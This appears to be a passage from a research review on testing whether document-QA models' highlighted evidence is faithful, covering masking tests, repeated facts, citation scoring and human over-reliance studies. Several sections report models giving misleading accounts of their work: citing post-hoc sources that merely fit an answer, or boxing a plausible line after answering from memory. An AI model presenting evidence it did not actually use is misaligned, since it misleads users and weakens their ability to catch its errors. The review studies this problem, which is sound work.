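Newer models seem to cope better with masking. For InternVL2.5-8B, hiding everything except the evidence on DocVQA pages raised the average log-probability by 0.652, which nearly doubles the probability of a typical token. Removing distracting text may have helped more than the page's unusual appearance hurt. But on LongDocURL, which consists of pages from long documents, the average log-probability fell by 0.060.

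There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Use a matched control.** Removing an equal area of other text makes the page look similarly damaged. Only the additional effect of removing the highlighted region then counts as evidence of reliance.
- **Replace the region with something natural.** White fill looks more like blank paper than black does, and another crop from the same image looks more natural still. On a document, one can also edit the text. If the total changes from "$180,000" to "$190,000" in the same font and the answer follows, this is better evidence than a change to an unrelated answer.
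- **Keep the text the same size.** A crop that enlarges the words tests the effect of magnification as well as sufficiency. Alternatively, one can give the model the masked page at a higher resolution. Raising Pix2Struct's limit from 512 to 4,096 patches makes each line of text about 2.8 times as tall.
- **Train on incomplete pages.** This makes masks familiar, but it also changes the model. A test of the retrained model may not reveal what the original relied on.

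Some systems allow cleaner removal. The models in the FPVG study receive a list of separate objects, so deleting one doesn't leave a blacked-out area in an image, although the shorter list may still be unusual. DocTrace's training included questions for which the selected pages lacked a necessary detail, and the model learned to reply that these questions were unanswerable. It should therefore be better prepared for missing evidence than a model trained to always answer.

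### Withholding answers that survive removal

A system could also run the removal test every time someone asks a question. It would answer, erase the region it cited, and answer again. If the answer stayed the same, the system would withhold it, because the cited region was apparently unnecessary.

In the DocTrace removal test, 55 of the 319 correct answers did not change, so this rule would have withheld 17% of the correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers the rule would also withhold, which Xiang and colleagues did not measure. Repeating the final stage would add about 5.4 seconds to the system's usual 7.3 seconds per question.

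Results for FPVG suggest that such a filter could improve accuracy but would leave most questions unanswered. Reich and colleagues tested UpDn on questions for which the usual answers differed from those in training. Their ratios of correct to incorrect answers imply that about 44% of well-grounded answers were correct, compared with 30% of the others. But only 19% of answers were well grounded, so the system would have answered about one question in five, and more than half of its answers would still have been wrong. FPVG also relies on annotations of the relevant objects, which are not available for new questions, so a practical filter would have to use the model's own highlight.

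Charts would be especially difficult for this rule. If a model reads "40" from the label above a bar and the system erases that label, the model may still estimate 40 from the height of the bar and the axis. The system would then withhold a correct answer even though the model had read it from the label. Erasing the bar and axis too would prevent this, but the erased region would then be much larger than the one the model cited.

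## What if the same fact appears in several places?

Documents often state the same fact more than once, in text as well as in charts. One question in MMLongBench-Doc, the benchmark of long PDFs used to test DocTrace, asks for the highest percentage of voters who said a campaign had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The answer is 92%, and the gold region is a chart on page 7. But the text on page 7 also gives this percentage, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this example to show the problems with recognizing only one location. A model that cites page 34 gets no credit, although a reader could confirm the answer there. And if a researcher erases the chart on page 7, the model can still find the percentage elsewhere, so the chart seems not to matter.

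### What counts as a copy

Yuan and colleagues divide each question into fact units, the individual facts needed to answer it. The mudslinging question has one fact unit, while a question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. An instance is any place that establishes a fact unit by itself. Instances marked in the benchmark are called gold, and all others are called copies.

A strict copy states the same value for the same thing. A loose copy supports the same conclusion less precisely, as "about a third" does for 33%. Passages that establish the fact only when read together don't count as copies, and neither does a pointer such as "see page 16". For a fact unit u, the equivalent evidence set is

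E(u) = gold instances of u ∪ strict copies of u

For the mudslinging question, this set has four members: the gold chart and three copies.

### How common are copies?

Yuan and colleagues audited 420 questions, 220 from MMLongBench-Doc and 200 from MMDocRAG. In MMDocRAG, a model receives 15 candidate quotes, which can be text or images, and has to cite the ones that support its answer. They left out questions whose answers have no specific location, such as how many line plots a report contains.

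| Sample | Questions | With a strict copy outside the gold | Including loose copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, test | 154 | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, development | 54 | 42.6% | – |
| MMDocRAG | 196 | 28.1% | 41.8% |

The team used the development sample to settle the annotation rules and takes its estimate from the test sample. The difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance, and the team can't fully explain it.

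An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation. Two people re-annotated 60 of the questions without seeing its labels. They agreed with each other almost perfectly on both benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less with Claude, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.87 on MMLongBench-Doc and 0.67 and 0.73 on MMDocRAG. They confirmed a strict copy in all 15 MMLongBench-Doc questions where Claude had found one, and in 13 of 15 such questions in MMDocRAG.

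On each benchmark, both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled free of them. If Claude missed copies at that rate throughout, the true share of questions with copies in the MMLongBench-Doc test sample would be 0.195 + 0.805 × 2/15, or about 30%. But with so few questions, the miss rate could be from 4% to 38%. The estimate of one in five is therefore probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

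Copies are most common in documents that summarize themselves. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a strict copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in collections of text, where 63% of facts in company filings also appeared in another passage, compared with 50% in patents, 25% in US law and 1.4% in Wikipedia.

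### What copies do to scores for location

When a search system returns a page with a copy of the fact instead of a gold page, the benchmark counts it as a miss. For the 46 MMLongBench-Doc questions with a strict copy on another page, a keyword search ranked a gold page first 20% of the time. This rises to 44% if any page in the equivalent set counts as correct. ViDoRe, which tests how well systems find document pages, has a similar problem. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) reports that in an evaluation on ViDoRe, 22% of queries had at least one retrieved page that could answer them but was not labelled as correct.

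Citation scores have the same fault. In one MMDocRAG question, the gold quote is a table, and a separate text passage restates the table's overall scores. GPT-4.1 cited both. The benchmark counted the passage as wrong, so precision was 0.5, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.67. If the passage had counted as correct, F1 would have been 1.

The benchmark can also penalize a model for citing too little. When two gold quotes state the same fact, a model that cites one has given enough evidence but loses recall for omitting the other. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems to correct both errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cites about five quotes per question, fell from 9th to 19th place, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model that cites about two rose from 20th to 4th. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11% of pairwise rankings reversed, mostly because of the change to recall.

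The audit didn't measure coverage, but coverage has the same weakness because its formula uses a single gold region. CoExVQA's gold region is the first line that matches the answer, so a box on a second valid match can have zero coverage. This mostly affects correct answers, since a model that takes its answer from a copy will usually be right. If a tenth of CoExVQA's correct answers came from boxes on copies outside the gold region, giving those boxes full credit would raise mean coverage on correct answers from 0.70 to 0.80. Coverage on incorrect answers would probably change less, because most of their boxes would still miss every valid match. Copies can therefore make the link between coverage and correctness look weaker than it is.

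A fairer score would use the highest coverage of any instance in the equivalent set, but this would also raise the scores of random boxes. If a fact appears in three well-separated places, a random box that takes up 3% of the page has up to a 9% chance of covering a given point in at least one of them. Any comparison with chance would therefore have to score random boxes against the same set.

Even when they give credit for any copy of the fact, these scores don't measure faithfulness. A model could read the chart on page 7, cite the sentence on page 34 and get full marks. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it post-rationalization when a model cites a source that fits an answer it already had instead of one it used. In their experiment with text documents, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

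### Masking one instance or all of them

Yuan and colleagues studied how copies affect removal tests by giving four models six pages at a time from MMLongBench-Doc documents. Three of the models read page images, and Qwen3-4B read the text. In 56 of these inputs, the fact also appeared on another of the six pages. In 98 controls, a text search had found the fact only in the gold region. The team first covered the gold lines with grey boxes, then every instance they had annotated.

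The table gives the results for the inputs with copies, except for the last column, which also includes the controls. That column shows how many correct answers changed when the team instead masked random lines with the same total area as all the instances.

| Model | Correct answers, nothing masked | Still correct, gold masked | Still correct, all instances masked | Survived the gold mask but not the full mask | Changed by random mask |
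|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 10.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 25 of its 29 correct answers when only the gold region was masked, but 9 when every instance of the fact was masked. The 16 answers that changed only in the second case depended on the fact, but a test that masks one region would suggest that they didn't depend on the evidence. Yuan and colleagues checked all 16 and found that the new answers were wrong. For example, one had changed from 92 to 72.

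The random masks changed far fewer answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the effect. But the samples are small, and the 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B could plausibly be between 37% and 75%. The figures also apply only when a copy is among the pages the model receives. If a fifth of questions have copies and about half of the correct answers to them show this effect, a single-region test would be misleading for about a tenth of correct answers. In the DocTrace removal test, which used the same benchmark, 17% of correct answers stayed correct after the cited blocks were masked. Copies may explain some of these.

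The controls also revealed hidden copies of some facts. Models should rarely answer correctly with the gold region masked, but 11% to 33% of correct answers survived. Among questions that a model couldn't answer without the document, the rate was still 20.4% for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1, above the team's preset limit of 20%. In most of these cases the fact was elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture that the text search had missed. In five of GPT-6.1's 19 cases, the model seems to have memorized the published source. Such answers survive both masks, so they can't inflate the 41–56% in the table.

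These results are a serious problem for systems such as EVICT, which withhold an answer if the model still gives it after the cited region is removed. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had cited the gold region every time, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers to questions with a copy, compared with 16% for the controls.

### Which instance did the model read?

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

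- **Is this region necessary?** Erasing the region answers this. The chart on page 7 is unnecessary if the model still answers 92%.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Erasing every instance answers this, provided that none remains visible.
- **Which instance did the model read?** Masking can't answer this.

Suppose a document gives the same figure, 92%, in a chart and in a sentence. One model reads the chart and uses the sentence only when the chart is missing. Another does the reverse. Both models still answer 92% when either the chart or the sentence is masked, so masking can't identify which one a model used in the original document.

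| Erased | Model that prefers the chart | Model that prefers the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 92 |
| Chart | 92 | 92 |
| Sentence | 92 | 92 |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

The two models give identical results in every test, but a highlight on the chart is faithful only for the model that uses the chart rather than the sentence when both are present.

Removing many random combinations of passages doesn't solve this either. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method that does this and fits a linear model to the results, which gives each passage a score for its effect on the answer. The aim is to find passages that caused the answer, including ones the model misread, and not just passages that support it. But copies share the credit. Suppose the answer is right whenever at least one instance remains, and each passage stays with probability ½. One instance then matters only when all the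 others are gone. If the fact appears in k places, the expected score of each is

score = (½)^(k−1)

Each instance of the fact gets a credit of 1 if it is the only one, 0.5 if there are two and 0.125 if there are four. In tests of this method with Qwen3-4B, Yuan and colleagues found that the gold passage received about a third as much credit when the fact had copies as it did in the controls. The combined credit of all instances was about the same as that of the gold passage in the controls. The scores of individual passages were not very stable, so only the averages are informative.

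A better way to identify the source is to make the instances disagree. If someone changes the chart to 81% and leaves the sentence at 92%, an answer of 81 almost certainly comes from the chart. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) similarly paired each of 229 charts with a text report that supported a different answer, then made either the chart or the report harder to read.

All six models moved away from a degraded chart more strongly than from a degraded report. When the sources were two arithmetic problems, one shown as an image and one given as text, five of the six did the opposite. A model's preference in one conflict may therefore not apply to other kinds of documents. In the chart test, the models were also told in the prompt that the sources conflicted, so they may have weighed them differently than they would weigh sources that agree.

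### Finding and masking the whole set

Set-level masking erases every member of the equivalent evidence set. Benchmarks don't usually list these sets, so Yuan and colleagues built a procedure to find them:

1. A vision-language model reads the region under test, along with the question and answer, and writes down the fact it provides and its key strings, such as "92%".
2. A text search finds other passages that contain a key string or resemble the fact.
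3. The model looks at each passage and decides whether it states the same fact by itself.
4. The procedure masks the original region and every passage that the model accepted.

They compared this with masking every block of text that contains a key string, without checking what it means. All the masks in this comparison cover whole blocks.

| What is masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B still correct | InternVL3-8B still correct | Qwen3-4B still correct | Masked area |
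|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold region only | 86% | 77% | 76% | – |
| Gold and verified copies | 38% | 35% | 32% | 1 |
| Gold and all key-string matches | 21% | 19% | 8% | 3.1 |
| All annotated instances | 24% | 23% | 20% | – |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, verified masking lowered survival by 48 points. Masking the annotated sets lowered it by 62 points, so verified masking closed 78% of the gap. The other two models had almost the same result. Masking an equal extra area of unrelated text changed survival by less than 5 points.

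Masking every key-string match removes the answer more reliably, but it covers about three times the area, much of it irrelevant. Only 27% of the extra blocks it masked were real copies, compared with 61% with verification. It also switched 9.5% of the correctly answered controls between right and wrong, compared with 3.3% with verification. A researcher who uses it can't easily tell whether an answer changed because the mask removed the fact or because it removed other useful text.

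Verification also leads to missed copies. Across the test documents, it found only about 55% of the pages with copies, short of the team's 70% target. An answer that stays the same after verified masking may therefore still depend on a copy that the procedure missed.

### Copies on a single page

CoExVQA and DocVXQA read one page at a time, so copies on other pages can't affect them. In the audit, 53 MMLongBench-Doc questions had a strict copy, and 46 of these had one on another page. The other seven had copies only on the gold page. The masking study had three such cases, too few to analyse.

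Other evidence suggests that repetition within a page is fairly common. *BoundingDocs* (Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues, 2025) combined several document datasets and marked every place where the answer's text occurs. In about 20% of cases, it occurred more than once on the same page. The team checked 172 of these cases by hand and found that 38% included at least one match unrelated to the question. If that rate held for all the repeated cases, about 12% of answers would have several valid locations on one page. The share may well be lower for DocVQA. The team looked for 20 pages with repeated answers from each source, but found only 13 among the 266 pages from the single-page version of DocVQA.

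Matching text is especially unreliable for numbers, where more than half of the checked cases included an unrelated match, such as a page number or reference code. Even a match in the right part of the page can be doubtful. On one receipt for political advertising, "$119,000.00" appears four times. Giovannini and colleagues accept all four as the gross amount, but one is the price of an entry, which equals the total only because the receipt has no other entries. A model that reads that line would give the wrong total for a receipt with two entries.

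Single-page benchmarks can also make repetition look rarer than it is. De Grandis and colleagues filtered out questions whose answers appeared in several places on the page, because these have no unique gold region. Yuan and colleagues compared the benchmark with their own annotations and found that it kept 68% of the questions whose answers appeared only once in the document, but only 37% of those whose answers were repeated. They didn't have the filtering records, so the difference may have other causes.

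CoExVQA's decoder receives only the boxed region, so a box containing one copy of the fact shows which copy the decoder used. Masking can't show this, and a removal test could still suggest that the box was unimportant. Suppose a company's name appears in the letterhead and under the signature, and the model boxes the one under the signature. If that name is erased, the model might box the letterhead instead and give the same answer.

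## Do highlighted regions help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A highlight that marks the right text can help a reader check an answer even if the model never used that text. For example, if a model answers what AMA stands for from its training data and then boxes the line with the full name, a reader can still confirm the answer there in seconds.

A faithful box can be less helpful, like the tight crop around "$180,000" that leaves out the word "total".

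To find out whether highlights help, a study needs to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI system is called over-reliance. The study also needs a control group that gets the same answers without highlights, because people can often check an answer by reading the page themselves.

### What the CoExVQA study measured

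Indrehus and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers, 11 of them students, who judged 12 examples each. In the first part, participants saw six pages with the question, CoExVQA's answer, its heatmap and its box. Four of the six answers were correct, but participants didn't know how many to expect. They said whether the explanation justified the answer and whether they thought the answer was right. In the second part, they saw six other pages without the model's answer and tried to answer the questions from the heatmap and box. CoExVQA had again answered four of the six questions correctly.

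| | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1: participant judged the answer correctly | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Part 1: explanation rated sufficient | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Part 1: quality of the box (1–7) | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Part 1: relevance of the heatmap (1–7) | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Part 2: participant found the right answer | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Part 2: confidence in own answer (1–7) | 6.4 | 3.4 |

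Participants were good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the study had no control group, so they might have done as well without the box. They could see the whole page, and many DocVQA questions are easy for a person who can read it. An experiment could test whether the box helps by giving half of the participants only the page and the answer, and the other half the box as well.

The figure of 0.91 also comes from only two wrong predictions, which all 17 people judged. Some of CoExVQA's mistakes are easy to spot, such as the bill total of "$1,000.00" beside a box with no readable text, so the result could easily depend on which two mistakes were chosen.

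Across the 34 judgements of wrong predictions, participants rated the explanation as sufficient in about 10 but thought the answer was right in only 3. So in at least seven cases, a participant accepted the explanation but rejected the answer. They may have meant that the box showed how the model went wrong, as a faithful explanation of a mistake should.

In the second part, the drop from 0.88 to 0.15 mostly reflects where the boxes were. If people answer from the box, as instructed, their success will usually depend on whether it contains the answer. CoExVQA's boxes contain much more of the gold region when its answers are correct, so one would expect a large drop, and even random boxes would produce some drop.

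Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't give people false confidence when the model fails. Average confidence fell to 3.4, but the standard deviation was 2.5, close to the maximum possible for that average on a seven-point scale. Only 5 of the 34 answers were right, so for ratings to vary this much, at least one person with a wrong answer must have given a confidence of 6 or 7. That person may have been misled, or may have been sure that the box contained no answer.

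Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They agreed that the box helped them verify answers (6.0), that the explanations helped them decide when to trust the model (5.5), and that the presentation was user-friendly (5.4). But they also agreed that the box sometimes highlighted text that didn't support the answer (5.4) and that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions (5.3).

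Participants gave an average rating of 5.8 to the statement "I would double-check answers even when the evidence looks strong." Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations don't induce blind trust. But the statement only covers what participants intend to do, and people in a study about checking answers have an obvious reason to agree with it.

### Can people rate a model's reasoning?

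Souibgui and colleagues ran two studies of DocVXQA's masks. In the larger one, 42 participants saw ten documents, each with a question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page. They rated each mask from 1 to 5 for context and clarity. Context was how sure they were that they could find the answer using only what the mask left visible. Clarity was whether the mask included only the necessary information, in a form that would "fully explain the model's reasoning".

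| Mask | Context | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, cut-off 0.50 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Last-layer attention, cut-off 0.25 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| ColPali | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| DocVXQA | 4.49 | 3.56 |

DocVXQA came first on both, but the attention masks were at a disadvantage because they show less of the page, which leaves less room for context. Across DocVQA, they leave about 4% and 8% of the page visible at these cut-offs, compared with 23% for both DocVXQA and ColPali. Participants had also been given the correct answer, so it is hard to judge how confidently they could have found it themselves.

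The comparison with ColPali is fairer, and Souibgui and colleagues repeated it in a second study. Twelve people each compared the two masks for 21 questions and preferred DocVXQA's in 163 of 252 choices (64.7%). Every participant preferred it more than half the time. The published margin of error, 58.4% to 70.6%, seems to treat all 252 choices as independent. Because the same 12 people judged the same 21 questions, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

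Both studies compare masks with other masks, so neither shows whether a mask is better than no mask. They also can't show whether masks help people catch mistakes, since participants weren't asked to judge whether an answer was right.

The clarity ratings can't measure faithfulness either, because participants had no way to observe the model's reasoning. If two models answered "American Medical Association" and highlighted the same line, but one took the name from that line and the other from its training, participants would see the same screen and have no reason to rate them differently. They can judge only plausibility, which is whether the mask would explain how a sensible reader reached the answer.

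The CoExVQA study has the same problem. Participants gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that the highlighted regions matched what the model relied on. But the instructions had already stated that the model generates its answer using only information inside the box. The ratings may reflect how much participants believed this, or how sensible the boxes looked.

### Studies with a control group

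*HoT* (2025) reports a controlled test of highlights in text. It introduces a method in which a language model marks the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its written reasoning. The researchers took 60 correct and 60 incorrect responses to arithmetic and reading questions and made a copy of each without highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see the responses with or without highlights and gave them up to two minutes per response to decide whether the answer was right.

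Highlights cut the time people took per response from 62 seconds to 47. They also made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of supporting text and source links separately. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant. Its answers appeared alone, with a paragraph of justification, with three links, or with both. The table compares the share of answers people accepted with and without each addition.

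| Addition to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights (*HoT*) | 79% → 84% | 28% → 45% |
| Justification (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Justification and links (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |

Only the links improved both rates when added alone. They led to independent and mostly accurate material, so a wrong answer could conflict with that material. The justifications, like the highlights in *HoT*, came from the same kind of system as the answer and often repeated the answer's mistake.

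The model can't change the text inside a highlighted region, but it chooses which text to highlight. If it picks the wrong line, the highlighted text will match its wrong answer.

Whether highlights like those in *HoT* are worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. They raised accuracy by 5.7 points on right answers and lowered it by 17.4 points on wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that are right, the two effects cancel when

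5.7p = 17.4(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.75. Below that, people judge answers less accurately with highlights than without. CoExVQA would be below it on both of its datasets, although its boxes might well have different effects.

For a model that is right 98% of the time, the highlights would raise people's overall accuracy in judging answers from 79% to 84%. But out of every 1,000 answers, people would accept about 9 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer. If the published standard deviations describe differences between students and the groups were about equal in size, the gain in accuracy on right answers could be due to chance, while the drop on wrong answers probably isn't.

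Other controlled studies are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists who saw only an AI system's assessment of chest X-rays with others who also saw an explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease cases. If that figure is their accuracy on X-rays with lesions, the whole improvement came from X-rays without lesions, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%, because an expert who can see what triggered a false alarm can dismiss it. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) also found better performance with explanations in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, an experiment in which 4,302 people classified reports as normal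 or abnormal.

### Do people look at the evidence?

Evidence can only expose a mistake if people read it, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

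Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

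Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often participants used the verdicts, but they did reduce checking. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 83% in the control group. Because the control group also had the evidence, the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence itself helped.

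A highlight is easier to reach than a link, but people still have to read what it marks. *PageGuide* (2026) presents a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, and reports that the average time to verify an answer fell from 73 to 67 seconds but hardly changed for wrong answers (76 and 77 seconds). People may also feel that checking is easier without getting better at it. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of highlighted evidence for AI agents that browse the web, ratings for ease of verification rose from 2.4 to 4.4 out of 5, but such ratings don't measure how many mistakes people caught.

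### When the evidence looks right

Highlights are most likely to mislead when they mark a plausible but wrong region. Suppose a table lists expenses for 1986 and 1987, and a model asked about 1987 copies the 1986 figure and highlights it. The highlight is faithful, but because its digits match the answer, it makes the mistake more convincing unless the reader also checks the column heading.

An unfaithful box can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. The model that has memorized what AMA stands for gives the right answer and highlights the right line, so the reader may conclude that it reads documents reliably. If the next letter comes from the American Management Association, the model might give its usual answer and highlight the letterhead. A reader who has stopped reading the highlighted text and only checks that the box is in a sensible place will miss the mistake.

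In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how apparent support for an AI system's answer affects experts' answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw the system's answer with passages from medical guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

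In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

The system highlighted relevant sentences in the passages, but a separate step selected them without access to the system's answer, so the highlights couldn't explain why the system chose that answer. Physicians could still find support for a wrong answer in the passages, perhaps because a passage about the right disease can seem to support a wrong treatment.

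These results don't prove that the passages caused physicians to change their minds. No group saw the answers without passages, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for the system's answer in the passages. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but trust was lower when people checked them.

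Telling people how good an explanation is might reduce over-reliance. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested scores for how well a vision-language model's written explanation fits the image and how well it distinguishes the answer from alternatives. On one set of questions about photographs, showing the product of the two scores reduced over-reliance by 15.4% compared with showing the explanation alone. The scores also worked better than random numbers displayed in the same way. But the study had no group without explanations, so the scores may only have undone some of the over-reliance that the explanations had caused.
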